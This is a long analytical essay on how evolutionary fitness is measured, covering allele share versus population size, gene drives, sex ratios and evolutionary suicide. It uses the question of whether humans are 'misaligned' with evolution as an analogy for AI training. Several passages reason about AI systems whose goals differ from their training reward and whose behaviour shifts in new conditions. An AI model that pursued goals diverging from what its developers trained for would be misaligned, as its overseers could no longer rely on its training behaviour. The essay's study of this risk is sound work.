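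Whether people pass up such chances is a question about their behaviour and wishes. The essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* treats it that way, and says its author wouldn't be at all eager to have their own atoms used for genetic fitness. Population genetics defines the measure of success but doesn't show who is pursuing it. TekhneMakre's charge depends on details of individual lives, which evolutionary theory leaves out, according to the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Kim Sterelny. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare the theory to statistical mechanics, which describes a gas without following each molecule, and say that it has no use for the biography of each organism.

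Williams's examples suggest how to tell a real shortfall from a harmless one. Certain fruit flies time some of their activities by the daily cycle of light, although they do so to benefit from humidity, which they are worse at anticipating directly. A person who eats because of hunger, with no thought of descendants, likewise responds to one thing and benefits through another, and Cannell is right not to call that a failure. But Williams also describes an instinct for choosing the sweetest fruit available, which once led people to ripe, nutritious fruit and now leads many of them to eat more candy than fruit, so the response no longer tracks the benefit. The charge of failure requires cases like this one, in which people who follow a drive end up with less representation in the gene pool than they could have had.

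### Counting relatives

The AI debate is about *inclusive* genetic fitness, so the reasoning also has to hold when help to relatives counts. It does, because allele shares are calculated the same way however the copies got into the next generation. Help that reaches every family equally still changes no allele's share, while R can gain share if only its carriers help their siblings.

The word "inclusive" doesn't decide the dispute in TekhneMakre's favour, because Hamilton's definition counts offspring. If every family in the town doubles in size, everybody's inclusive fitness doubles too, and an optimist could fairly say that humans have a great deal of it. Inclusive fitness becomes relative only when a biologist uses it to predict which allele will spread. That prediction compares carriers with non-carriers, so the shared doubling cancels as before. Hamilton did propose that selection maximises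 inclusive fitness, but *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* notes that he was appealing to the same idea of Fisher's that later work undermined.

Relatives also make it harder to say who has fallen short, since counting someone's children is no longer enough. A niece or nephew counts for half a child, so someone who forgoes two children can make up the loss with four nieces or nephews who would not have been born, or would not have survived, without that person's help. It would take sixteen children of first cousins, since each counts for an eighth of a child.

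## The case that fitness has no single measure

Cannell and TekhneMakre disagree about how to measure evolutionary success, but each thinks there is a right way to do it. Some biologists disagree with both, and think that "fitness" covers several quantities, each suited to some questions and misleading for others. In the AI debate, similar doubts lead to the more radical claim that evolution never had a single target for humans to hit or miss.

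*On geometric mean fitness* gives the plainest version of the biologists' case, arguing that "there is no universally correct measure" of fitness, although people expect one correct definition because Darwin's theory is so general. It argues against Takacs and Bourrat, who had looked for a measure that would always be right. Both have since co-authored the paper by Smith and colleagues, which concludes that the appropriate measure depends on the exact biological question.

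### Speed, economy and competitiveness

Masel (2014), in *Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions*, splits fitness into three parts. The first, r, is how fast a type multiplies when there is plenty of room, measured per day or per year. The second, K, is how efficiently a type uses resources. If each individual needs 1/K of the territory, the territory can support K of them, so K is a population density. The third, c, is the ability to win contests for territory or mates against members of the same species. It has no unit, because only its ratio to the population's average matters.

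Economy is the part that bears most directly on headcounts. Masel's equation for the growth of type i is

dN_i/dt = r_i · N_i · (1 − D),  where D = N₁/K₁ + N₂/K₂ + …

D, the fraction of the territory in use, is the same for every individual in a well-mixed population. Two types with the same r therefore grow by the same percentage, even if their values of K differ.

Suppose that K is 1,000 for an ordinary type and 2,000 for a thrifty one that needs half as much land. Start with 990 ordinary individuals and 10 thrifty ones. They occupy 99% and 0.5% of the territory, which leaves 0.5% free. Both types grow at the same rate until the land is full, reaching about 995 and 10.05, so the thrifty type still makes up 1% of the population. Selection therefore does not favour an allele for thrift, even though the same land would support 2,000 individuals if they were all thrifty.

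Selection doesn't favour wastefulness here either. A wasteful type gains share only if its wastefulness comes with some other advantage, such as faster breeding. Older theory, beginning with the ecologist Robert MacArthur, predicted that crowding would favour a higher K. His equation compares the total population with each type's own K, as if all the land that thrifty individuals saved went to other thrifty individuals. Masel argues that this mixes thrift with competitive ability, since saved land is normally open to everyone.

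The result changes when types live apart. Masel describes experiments in which biologists put single microbial cells into separate droplets of growth medium, let each multiply to fill its droplet, then mix all the cells and start again. If half the droplets start with a type that reaches 1,000 cells and half with a more economical type that reaches 2,000, the economical type goes from half to two thirds of the mixture in one round, because no rival in its droplet uses the resources it saves. This is group selection, and the number of cells per droplet does predict which type wins, though that type still wins by outnumbering a rival.

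Competitive ability works the other way round. To include it, Masel separates births from deaths. For types that have the same birth rate b and death rate μ but differ in c, the equation is

dN_i/dt = b · N_i · (1 − D + (c_i/c̄) · D) · (1 − D) − μ · N_i,

where c̄ is the average of c in the population. When the territory is nearly empty, D is close to 0 and c hardly matters. As it fills up, types with above-average c take more of the remaining space. But the ratio c_i/c̄ averages exactly 1 over the population, so when the equations for all types are added together, c disappears:

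dN/dt = b · N · (1 − D) − μ · N.

A strong competitor can replace all its rivals without changing the size of the population at any point. If everybody's c doubles, c̄ doubles too and nothing changes. Of the three parts, only c is purely relative, since raising everyone's r makes the population grow faster and raising everyone's K lets it grow larger. Masel's best examples come from sexual selection, where animals choose the best mate they can find rather than one who meets a fixed standard. Males may evolve ever more persuasive displays, and females ever better ways of spotting fakes, without limit and without affecting population size.

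The logistic equation that Masel adapts was originally partly about people. The mathematician Verhulst used it in 1845 to describe the availability of farmland or lodging. Better farming would raise the carrying capacity, K, for everyone without changing allele frequencies.

Real animals can differ on these dimensions too. Masel cites wild killifish that had adapted to low or high population density. The low-density fish had a higher r, the high-density fish were better competitors, and both had the same carrying capacity, the population size an environment can sustain. Which fish are fitter therefore depends on the population density.

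This is good evidence against one all-purpose ranking, but the difference in units is less conclusive than it might seem. Masel's equations combine speed, economy and competitiveness into a single growth rate at any given moment. There is no fixed way to weigh them against each other because their importance changes with crowding. They also don't always conflict. In several kinds of microbes and insects, r and K rise together almost in proportion, which Masel thinks may reflect differences in death rates that affect both. So some types are better on more than one measure, though there are exceptions among bacteria and yeast.

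### Offspring per lifetime or growth per month

A conflict can arise between measures that both look like plain reproductive success. Smith and colleagues compare the expected number of offspring in a lifetime, W, with the growth rate per unit of time, r. If individuals give birth at rate b and die at rate d, an average life lasts 1/d, so

W = b/d  and  r = b − d.

Neither number can be worked out from the other alone, and they can rank types in opposite orders. Take two invented types of bird, with rates per month:

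| Type | b | d | W = b/d | r = b − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Fast | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |

The slow type leaves more offspring per lifetime, while the fast type multiplies more quickly in an empty habitat. Which one wins depends on how the population stops growing. In *The nest site lottery*, Argasinski and Broom (2013) study a case in which every newborn must find an empty nest site or die. If a fraction u of the sites is empty, each newborn survives with probability u, and a type's growth rate becomes b · u − d.

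For these birds, the fast type has the higher growth rate until a quarter of the sites are full (u = 0.75), and the slow type has the higher rate from then on. The fast type stops growing once half the sites are full, but the slow type keeps growing until two thirds are full, by which time the fast type is dying out. So in a stable, crowded population, the type with the highest W wins. If several types tie on W, Argasinski and Broom find that selection favours the one with the highest r. They describe this as a two-stage procedure that replaces any single measure.

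Chance adds another complication. Smith and colleagues simulate a plant whose seeds can either germinate or wait in the soil, where a small fraction die each year. Seeds that germinate in a drought year leave no offspring. A type whose seeds all germinate every year has the highest average yield, but the first drought wipes it out. Biologists therefore use the geometric mean, which multiplies the growth factors for n years together and takes the nth root. Factors of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a geometric mean of 0, which matches the type's extinction.

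Even the geometric mean can mislead when numbers are small. In the simulation, a new type's long-run growth rate was highest when about 80% of its seeds germinated, but its chance of surviving its first 20 generations was highest at a considerably lower percentage. Types that germinate a smaller share of their seeds fluctuate less, so they are less likely to die out by chance. A plant breeder who wanted fast growth should therefore recommend a different type from a conservationist who wanted a lineage to persist. Smith and colleagues chose small populations to make this effect visible, and it would be weaker in large ones.

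Smith and colleagues also propose a new measure, for types that coexist. In the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, Hawks fight over food and Doves avoid fights. If fights do enough harm, each type does well when rare, so neither eliminates the other and each only replaces itself in the long run. To compare them, Smith and colleagues put a single Hawk into a population of Doves and add up the number of Hawks alive at every time step until the line dies out. They then do the same for a Dove among Hawks and take the ratio of the two totals. This measure of fitness brings back headcounts, but it uses them to compare two types in the same conditions, whereas Cannell's figure of eight billion is not compared with that of any rival type.

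### When relative fitness is enough

Most population geneticists give each genotype one fixed relative fitness and leave out population size. Bertram and Masel (2017), in *Density-dependent selection and the limits of relative fitness*, ask when this is valid. The usual justification is that selection is weak and population size changes slowly.

A geneticist who measures a new type's selection coefficient at the start and treats it as fixed can predict too slow a spread. Suppose deaths come only from crowding, and the new type suffers 20% fewer of them. As it takes over, the population settles at a size 25% larger than before. The new type's advantage also ends up 25% larger, because there is more crowding to be protected from.

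Bertram and Masel think such models exaggerate the problem because they leave out the large surplus of young that many species produce. In their model, adults hold territories and scatter offspring at random over the vacant ones. If several land in the same territory, one survives, chosen by a lottery weighted by competitive ability. Selection can be severe among the young while the number of adults barely changes. Fixed relative fitnesses describe even strong selection almost exactly, so long as it acts on only one trait (birth rate, death rate or competitive ability) and the population starts near its stable size. They fail when strong selection acts on two or more of these traits together, or when the population is far from stable. Bertram and Masel mention wild fruit flies, whose numbers boom and crash with the seasons while selection on them changes direction.

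Human population size has long been far from stable, but that is not a reason to prefer the headcount, because growth is not itself a sign of selection. The equation p′ = p · W_A / W̄ is only arithmetic, so it holds within each generation whatever happens to population size. Rapid growth does undermine the assumption that fitness values stay fixed from one generation to the next, so geneticists have to keep remeasuring W_A and W_B, and perhaps model crowding as well.

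### Strength and target

In the AI debate, the third position usually starts from the claim that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, while the trait itself is what gets selected. If a breeder who likes pale moths lets 90% of them breed but only 60% of the dark ones, pale moths have a fitness of 1.5 relative to dark moths. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the figure of 1.5 only measures how strongly the breeder favours it.

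In nature, the favoured traits also keep changing. Soot from English factories once made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, so they became common. Cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale ones. Some strains of bacteria replace one another in a cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote can kill off its competitors, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy. Strains that stop making it then do better, and strains that also drop the antidote do better still, until there are enough of them for a poisoner to invade again.

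If this is right, evolution selected humans for a long and shifting list of traits, such as hunger, sexual desire, curiosity and attachment to children. People still have them all. Someone who paints instead of having children is following one of these drives at the expense of another, as people presumably always have. The argument from evolution would then lose its main example of failure. Some people conclude that an AI system should stick to its target at least as well as humans have stuck to theirs, because developers can reward the same thing throughout training.

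One objection is that the measure of success stayed the same while the traits that achieved it changed. When a program learns Go by playing ever stronger opponents, a tactic may win early in training and lose later. Training then favours a different tactic, but the program is still being trained to win. Dark wings and bacterial poisons seem to be tactics in the same sense, and success in out-reproducing rivals decides which of them spread. The defence is that a win at Go always looks much the same, whereas a bacterium gains first by making poison and later by not making it. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, because making poison was only ever a means for the bacterium's lineage to out-reproduce its rivals.

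Another objection is that the view is too hard to refute. If the target is defined as whatever traits selection favoured, such as having two eyes, then people are almost certain to still have those traits. Finding that they do is little evidence of how well selection controls what its products will do next.

The objection that matters most for AI is that the argument from evolution doesn't need a single target. It needs only drives that are abstract enough to produce new behaviour in new circumstances. The curiosity that once led people to taste unfamiliar plants now leads some of them to build rockets. People have always feared disease, but for nearly all of history they couldn't eliminate one. They then eradicated smallpox within a few generations, without acquiring any new drive. If an AI system's behaviour can change that much while its drives stay the same, its developers can't rely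 on how it behaved in training.

Defenders of the view reply that our ancestors would have cheered the end of smallpox. They add that human values have stayed recognisable, since people today can still understand what motivates Homer's heroes, and that an AI system that kept its values as well in new situations would be welcome. The argument is fair for smallpox but less convincing for birth control, which prevents the births that the drive for sex used to produce. By this stage, though, the dispute is about how far behaviour strays when conditions change, and choosing a fitness measure will not settle it.

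The distinction between strength and target is also less reassuring than its supporters suggest. In some common methods of training AI by trial and error, the reward is a number that scales how much the system is adjusted after an action, much as a selection coefficient scales the change in an allele's share. This strengthens some behaviours over others, but it does not guarantee that the finished system will have high reward as its goal. That is very close to Soares's original worry.

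### Many targets fit the same history

Another argument for the third position is that no one could identify a single target of selection from the past alone. For most of human history, people who left many grandchildren also left many copies of their DNA, many people who resembled them, and many descendants a few centuries later. Past selection is consistent with any of these as its target, and also with endless artificial variations, such as leaving many grandchildren until the year 2000 and collecting stamps after that.

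Such targets diverge only in new conditions, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined treatment that replaces a child's DNA. We can't tell from the past whether parents who accept it have failed, because no such treatment existed. AI developers face much the same difficulty, because a system's good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

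So it is a mistake to claim that one of these was evolution's true target and then fault humans for missing it. Many targets remain possible, but the same history makes species size a poor candidate. Masel's thrifty type would have doubled the population without gaining any share of it, while a strong competitor can take over without increasing the population. If population size had been the target, selection in a well-mixed population would have favoured the thrifty type and given the competitor no advantage.

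### Which species is winning?

Comparisons between species depend even more on the choice of measure. The most numerous known species may be *Pelagibacter communis*, an ocean bacterium with something like 10²⁸ members, more than a billion billion for every human. Plants rank first by mass, especially trees, which grew large by competing with one another for light. Algae and grasses rank highest by the flow of energy through living things. Humans probably rank first by energy controlled, if that includes power stations and the fuel in car engines.

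All four rankings describe something real, but probably none of them ranks fitness. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* uses the example of a cat and a virus. A dangerous virus may strongly influence which cats survive, so selection is at work. Two cats can be compared for fitness because they face the same environment and one could take the other's place. Neither is true of a cat and a virus, so there is no legitimate way to say which is fitter. The same should apply to a human and an ocean bacterium.

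This weakens Cannell's argument less than it might seem. He compares humans with extinction and with what one would expect of a great ape, and neither comparison depends on whether bacteria outnumber us. His critics don't need to rank species either, because humans would be just as good an example for them if there were only ten thousand of us.

### What the choice of question settles

Fitness can be measured in several ways, but the measures aren't interchangeable. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* examines how results depend on the way laboratories express a mutant's share of the population, how long they let it compete and which cells they compare it with. In yeast and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, these choices changed the size of the measured advantages and sometimes the ranking of the mutants. The article recommends defining fitness consistently, which implies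 that some definitions are better than others.

Biologists choose which question to ask, but the answer can still be objective. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* argues that some senses of fitness depend on the practical side of research, while others may allow it to be a perfectly objective feature of a population. Once a biologist has specified the birds, the habitat and the length of time, the claim that the slow type will replace the fast one is either true or false.

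Population size is an obvious way to judge whether humanity has avoided extinction, and relative fitness can't help with that question. Evidence about what selection favoured in human ancestors has to come from differences between people who carried different alleles. Cannell answers the extinction question well. But the claim that evolution got what it selected for is about what selection favoured, and he can't support it by pointing out that fitness has many definitions.

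The second question still has more than one answer, depending mostly on the time span chosen. A person with two children may have more descendants in 200 years than a neighbour with six, just as a plant that holds back some of its seeds can outlast one that germinates them all. Counting children is therefore not enough to prove TekhneMakre's claim that people pass up chances to spread their genes. The claim is easiest to prove for a healthy adult who chooses not to have children and doesn't help relatives raise theirs, because that person leaves no copies of their genes after either one generation or 200 years.

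## When an allele spreads while its population shrinks

The choice between population size and allele frequency matters most when an allele spreads without making its population grow. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre describes two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy of A makes every organism in the species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects, so its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but each copy makes every organism reproduce slightly more. TekhneMakre predicts that A will reach fixation even if the species goes extinct as a result, and that B will disappear. Another commenter says that B should spread if evolution favours whatever raises the total number of gene copies, and that a simulation or a convincing argument that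 B does spread would change their mind.

### Following gene A to fixation

TekhneMakre gives no numbers, but the haploid model of one generation can supply some. Let p be the share of the population that carries A, and let

W(non-carriers) = 1.1 − 0.3p  and  W(carriers) = 1.1 · (1.1 − 0.3p).

While A is rare, a non-carrier leaves about 1.1 surviving offspring. When nearly everyone has A, a non-carrier leaves only 0.8. Carriers do 10% better than non-carriers at every stage, so the odds of A (carriers divided by non-carriers) rise by 10% each generation whatever the population is doing. To go from a share of 1% to a share of 99%, the odds have to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes

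ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96 generations.

The size of the population depends on mean fitness,

W̄ = (1.1 − 0.3p) · (1 + 0.1p),

which starts at about 1.10, drops below 1 when p reaches about 0.49, and ends at 0.88. A population of 10,000 with 100 carriers would develop like this:

| Generation | Share of A | Carriers of A | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 6% | 3,900 | 61,000 |
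| 48 | 49% | 136,000 | 275,000 |
| 60 | 75% | 144,000 | 191,000 |
| 80 | 95% | 28,500 | 29,900 |
| 96 | 99% | 4,300 | 4,300 |

For the first 48 generations, the population grows and A looks like a success on either measure. After that the population shrinks, eventually by 12% a generation. The number of A carriers starts to fall after generation 55, but A's share keeps rising to the end. About 65 generations after the last row, one individual is left on average.

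Anyone who expected selection to maximise an allele's copies would have wrongly predicted that A would not spread. But A's frequency doesn't measure population size, so predicting the collapse requires W̄, which depends on absolute fitness. Models with a fixed population size, which Drossel's *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes as the usual kind, give the same result for A as for a harmless allele with the same 10% advantage.

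One detail of the example matters more than TekhneMakre's wording suggests. He has each *copy* of A do harm, so the damage depends on the number of carriers, whereas in the table it depends on their share. Damage that depends on the number eases as the population falls. Suppose each copy takes 0.00001 off the W of non-carriers, and carriers still do 10% better. Once everybody carries A,

W = 1.1 · (1.1 − 0.00001 · N),

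which equals 1 when N is about 19,000, and the population settles there instead of dying out. A takes over in both versions. Extinction requires a kind of harm that doesn't fade when numbers drop, such as a shortage of fertile females.

If B is the rival allele of the same gene, the non-carriers of A are the carriers of B, so B needs no separate calculation. A population made up entirely of B would grow by 10% every generation, yet once A appears, B falls from 99% to 1% in the same 96 generations. B declines because its help benefits everyone equally, which leaves the alleles' shares unchanged, while giving that help lowers only its carriers' fitness.

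### Mosquitoes in cages

Biologists have produced something close to gene A in the laboratory. It is a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, built one for the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* and put it inside *doublesex*, a gene that mosquitoes need to develop as females. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the drive makes an enzyme that cuts the ordinary copy of *doublesex* on the partner chromosome. The cell then repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

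Males with one copy of the drive passed it to about 96% of their offspring, and females with one copy passed it to more than 99%. The drive doesn't harm males. Females with one copy had about half the usual number of offspring. Females with two copies develop some male features, can't take a blood meal and lay no eggs.

The drive spreads because, averaged over the sexes, a rare drive leaves about 1.45 times as many copies as an ordinary allele would. A parent passes an ordinary allele to half of its offspring, and a male carrier transmits the drive almost twice as often. A female carrier transmits it to nearly all of her offspring but has half as many, so she passes on about as many copies as she would of an ordinary allele. Carriers in TekhneMakre's example gain by having more offspring, whereas mosquitoes with the drive have no more offspring than others, and often fewer, but pass the drive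 to a larger share of them.

Kyrou and colleagues started each of two cages with 300 ordinary females, 150 ordinary males and 150 males that had one copy of the drive, so the drive began at a frequency of 12.5%. They counted all the eggs in each generation and raised the next one from 650 eggs picked at random. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the percentage of carriers stayed at about 65–70% from generation 4 to generation 8, then rose to 100% at generation 11, and generation 12 produced no eggs. Because each generation began with 650 eggs as long as enough were laid, counting the mosquitoes would have given little warning of the collapse.

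In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in cages about 300 times larger. Generations overlapped, and the mosquitoes had separate areas for swarming and resting. The team released mosquitoes carrying the drive into four of the six cages. All four populations died out after 245 to 311 days, while the two without the drive kept laying eggs. Egg numbers fell clearly only after the drive's frequency had passed 90%.

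So for most of those months, the drive's rising frequency was a better sign of the coming decline than the number of eggs was. But only people who already knew how two copies affect a female could have predicted the decline from it, because a harmless allele can also reach 90%.

These are real populations, but people designed the drive and released it in closed rooms that no healthy mosquitoes could enter. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* (North, Burt and Godfray, 2020) covers a million square kilometres of West Africa, but only in simulation.

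A population can also collapse without any allele spreading by itself. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes an element that sterilises every female who inherits it, so only sons can pass it on. Even if a father passed it to all his offspring, half the copies would end up in sterile daughters, so its frequency would at best stay the same. The element eliminated caged populations because the researchers repeatedly released more carriers.

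### Sons and daughters

Sex ratios are a natural case in which selection does not maximise population growth. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), each mother on one side of a mountain has two sons and two daughters, while each mother on the other side has one son and three daughters. Since one male can father the young of many females, the side with more daughters produces 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. If selection favoured large populations, most animals would have far more daughters than sons.

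Where males are scarce, a son gives his parents more grandchildren than a daughter does. In a population with three females to every male, an average son fathers twelve young while a daughter bears four. A mother with three daughters and one son has 24 grandchildren, and a mother with four sons would have 48. An allele for having sons therefore spreads until males are no longer scarce, slowing population growth as it spreads.

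Humans also have about as many sons as daughters, and Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that selection between individuals has far outweighed selection between groups in our species. The theory actually predicts that parents will put equal total resources into sons and daughters, so equal numbers follow only if boys and girls take about the same resources to raise. The human sex ratio is good evidence against the idea that selection acts on population size, because it is an ordinary trait that nobody engineered.

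Some alleles distort the sex ratio much further. Yudkowsky describes mice in which a variant of the male sex chromosome causes a father to have only sons, all of whom inherit it. An ordinary male passes his version to only half of his young. Carriers mate as successfully as other males, so the ratio of carriers to other males doubles every generation. If 1% of males have the variant at the start, about 56% have it after seven generations. After fourteen generations, more than 99% have it, only about three births in a thousand are female, and males have almost no mates left.

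Yudkowsky also gives a more vivid version of gene B, a "Frodo gene" whose bearer dies to save the entire species. Every other member benefits, whether or not it has the gene, but the bearer has no more offspring. The gene therefore becomes rarer with each rescue, until no bearers are left.

The harm can also arrive long after the allele has spread. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a set of genes allows DNA to be copied without errors. Most mutations are harmful, so carriers do better than their rivals, and they can still acquire the occasional useful mutation by mating with non-carriers. Once the whole species carries the genes, no new mutations occur. Ten thousand years later an ice age begins, and the species can't adapt.

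### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists use the term *evolutionary suicide* for selection that drives a population to extinction. Much of the work on it is theoretical. William Muir and Richard Howard proposed a well-known model, the "Trojan gene", in 1999 while studying the risks of releasing genetically engineered fish. *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* summarises the hypothesis that engineered males grow larger and so get more mates, but their offspring are less likely to survive.

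Suppose males that carry an allele get four times as many matings as other males, but young that inherit it survive 70% as often as other young. While the allele is rare, males transmit it 4 · 0.7 = 2.8 times as successfully as an ordinary allele, and females 0.7 times as successfully. The average is 1.75, so the allele spreads. Once every male carries it, none has a mating advantage, but all the young still survive at 70% of the old rate. A population that used to replace itself exactly now shrinks by 30% a generation, unless the survivors do better with fewer competitors.

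The result depends on how the fish mate. The carp study traced the fathers of 1,138 offspring and found that males of every size had bred, whether engineered or not. Carp spawn in groups, which probably gives large males little chance to keep others away. If engineered males have no mating advantage and their young survive less well, the average falls below 1 and the gene dies out. Muir and Howard based their model on the Japanese medaka, in which larger males do have a mating advantage.

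Clear examples from the wild are harder to find. A population that died out this way leaves no living carriers to study, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such extinctions are rare. Yudkowsky suspects that many diseases have vanished after evolving to kill their hosts too quickly, but he doesn't know of any that people have observed doing so.

Cancer is a more familiar case. Some cells divide faster than their neighbours and increase in both number and share until the body dies and they die with it. Neither measure would predict this. Multicellular animals can exist only because they have strong mechanisms that keep their cells from evolving this way.

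### Resistance and isolation

Cannell expects selection on larger groups to work against a gene like A. He cites as evidence the many defences organisms have against transposable elements and retroviruses.

Such defences do evolve, sometimes quickly. Before the *doublesex* drive, the same laboratory had tried one that disrupts a different fertility gene. According to *Second WIN International Conference*, a report on a 2018 meeting about insecticide resistance, this earlier drive spread as predicted for four generations and was disappearing from generation 8 onwards. Kyrou and colleagues explain that when the enzyme cuts a chromosome, the cell sometimes makes a small repair error that leaves the gene working but prevents the enzyme from cutting it again. These resistant variants were present by generation 2 and stopped the drive completely.

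These variants saved the population, but they spread because females who had them could still breed when others were sterile. Another commenter on Cannell's post pointed out that selection within the population is enough to explain this. Genes that a drive doesn't carry along can raise their own fitness by blocking it, so the commenter expected defences to evolve wherever that is easy enough.

Whether resistance evolves before the population collapses depends partly on luck. Kyrou and colleagues chose their target in *doublesex* because mosquitoes seem unable to tolerate changes there. Among 765 wild mosquitoes from eight African countries, they found only one variant at the site, at a frequency of 2.9%, and the enzyme could cut that one too in a test tube. New mutations appeared in the cages, but none of those they detected restored the gene's function. They still don't claim that resistance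 to the drive is impossible, because a larger population over a longer time would produce more mutations.

A selfish element can also spread throughout a species without destroying it. P elements are transposons that seem to have entered a species of fruit fly in the mid-twentieth century. Yudkowsky notes that they reached every population of the fly within 50 years, and the flies are still common.

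Cannell also argues that a species consists of many local groups with limited movement between them, so a harmful gene can take over one group, which then loses out to its neighbours. Yudkowsky allows that this may keep the all-male variant rare in mice, though he calls it speculation. He thinks that if mice migrated and formed a single breeding population, the variant would probably drive them extinct.

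We can use gene A to estimate how isolated the groups have to be. The population in the table lasts for about 160 generations. By Haldane's approximation, a carrier who moves to a stable group without A has roughly a 20% chance of founding a lasting line there. If a doomed group sends out more than about five such migrants before it dies out, A reaches new groups faster than the old ones die. Groups can be less isolated when the allele does its harm quickly, as the all-male variant does, because a group then has less time to send out migrants. Selection between groups can therefore stop some harmful alleles, but only if groups carrying them die out faster than the alleles reach new groups. The same would be true of selection between species.

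A breeder can create this isolation deliberately. Hens in shared cages injure one another by pecking, and a bird may lay well partly by bullying its cage-mates. In an experiment published in 1996, Muir, who later co-wrote the Trojan gene model, kept families of hens in shared cages and bred from the best *cages* rather than the best individual birds. Within a few generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9%, and the number of eggs per hen more than doubled. Alleles that made hens better cage-mates played the role of gene B. They spread because the benefit stayed inside the cage, mostly among birds that carried the same alleles. Because each cage held relatives, Hamilton's theory explains the result as well as group selection does. On either explanation, those alleles became more common across all the cages combined.

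### Whether extinction can count as success

One commenter on Cannell's post thought that such cases discredit allele share as a measure. He imagined a species in which larger individuals attract more mates, so bodies grow until the species no longer fits its niche and dies out. He called these cases "failure modes rather than the utility function", meaning that they can't be what evolution was aiming for. TekhneMakre asked what standard he was using to call something a failure.

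The commenter is right that extinction is a terrible outcome for the species. But TekhneMakre's measure is for working out which allele will replace its rivals, and it does that correctly even when the replacement leads to extinction. Calling an allele successful by this measure doesn't imply that its spread is good.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre later gives up the idea that evolution has a utility function at all. He compares it to a program that reliably finds fast chip layouts but doesn't plan ahead or rank possible futures of the world from good to bad. If evolution is like this, it has no point of view from which extinction is a success or a failure.

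This weakens the commenter's objection, but TekhneMakre also has to restate his charge. Instead of saying that humans betray evolution's goals, he now says that a process selected hard for one thing and produced agents who pursue another, which he calls "selection-misalignment". Cannell replies that evolution does have a direction, towards fitness in the current environment, and that this is enough to call it an optimiser. But it is not enough to justify measuring evolutionary success by population size, because gene A spreads throughout all 96 generations while the population first grows and then shrinks.

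### When the two measures agree

TekhneMakre says that his example depends on a niche of fixed capacity, and he concedes an exception for unfilled niches, where the two measures should agree. The two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are an example, since the faster one gains both more cells and a larger share. In a nearly empty habitat, the speed of multiplication, which Masel calls r, determines both.

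The two measures pick the same winner when each type multiplies at a rate that doesn't depend on which other types are present. Spare room alone doesn't guarantee this. The population in the table has no size limit, yet A still makes it shrink by harming the others. Empty space helps because it removes competition for resources, the most common way types harm each other. TekhneMakre's example is therefore stronger than he claims, since it works in an open habitat as well as a full one.

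His concession could still help Cannell if technology kept opening up the human niche. Cannell measures human success over about 10,000 years, and farming and medicine have greatly raised the number of people the land can support. The population grew from about four million to eight billion, a factor of 2,000. That would have taken 11 generations if every couple had raised four children, but it took about 400, an average growth of roughly 2% a generation. Couples with enough land and food have often raised four children or more, so the niche was probably close to full for most of that time, with better farming slowly raising the limit and births soon catching up. The open habitat reasonably describes only the periods of fast growth, above all the last two centuries.

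Even in those periods, the measures agree only on which type does best. An allele whose carriers multiplied faster than other people, without harming them, became both more numerous and more frequent. But a tractor or a vaccine helps people whichever alleles they carry, so technology can support billions more people without giving any allele an advantage.

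## What eight billion people shows about selection on human alleles

Farming began about 10,000 years ago, when a few million people were alive. Nobody counted them, and a start of five million rather than the earlier four makes the arithmetic easier without changing the conclusions. Since then the number of copies of a typical gene has grown 1,600-fold, from ten million to sixteen billion. Over 400 generations, that growth requires a mean fitness of

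W̄ = 1,600^(1/400) ≈ 1.0186.

The two headcounts determine only the average fitness, which is about 1.0186. Allele A could be far fitter than its rival, slightly less fit or equally fit, and the average would be the same.

### The same growth for four different alleles

Suppose an allele starts at a frequency of 10%, which is one million copies. The table shows its position 400 generations later if its carriers have a constant advantage or disadvantage relative to everyone else.

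| Fitness of carriers compared with others | Share at the end | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 86% | 13.7 billion |
| The same | 10% | 1.6 billion |
| 1% lower | 0.2% | 32 million |
| 2% lower | 0.003% | 550,000 |

With a 1% disadvantage, the allele's odds start at 1 to 9 and shrink by 1% each generation, so after 400 generations they are 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8% of their starting value. Selection has removed 98% of the allele's share, but the allele has 32 times as many copies as at the start because the population grew faster than that share fell. The number of copies would have fallen only if the disadvantage were more than about 1.85%. Cannell judges human success by counting gene copies, and by that measure an allele that selection has almost eliminated would be successful.

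The shares in the table depend on the fitness difference and the number of generations, not on when the population grew. They would be the same if the population had stayed at five million until 1800 and then grown rapidly. They are expected values, so they leave out drift. If five million people had mated at random, drift would typically have moved a neutral allele at 10% frequency by less than 0.2 percentage points over the whole period. People actually lived in much smaller groups with limited mixing, so drift moved many alleles a good deal further.

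### Family size and the opportunity for selection

Selection can act only if people differ in how many children they raise. In 1958 the American geneticist James Crow proposed a measure of these differences, which geneticists call the opportunity for selection:

I = (variance in the number of surviving offspring) / (mean number)².

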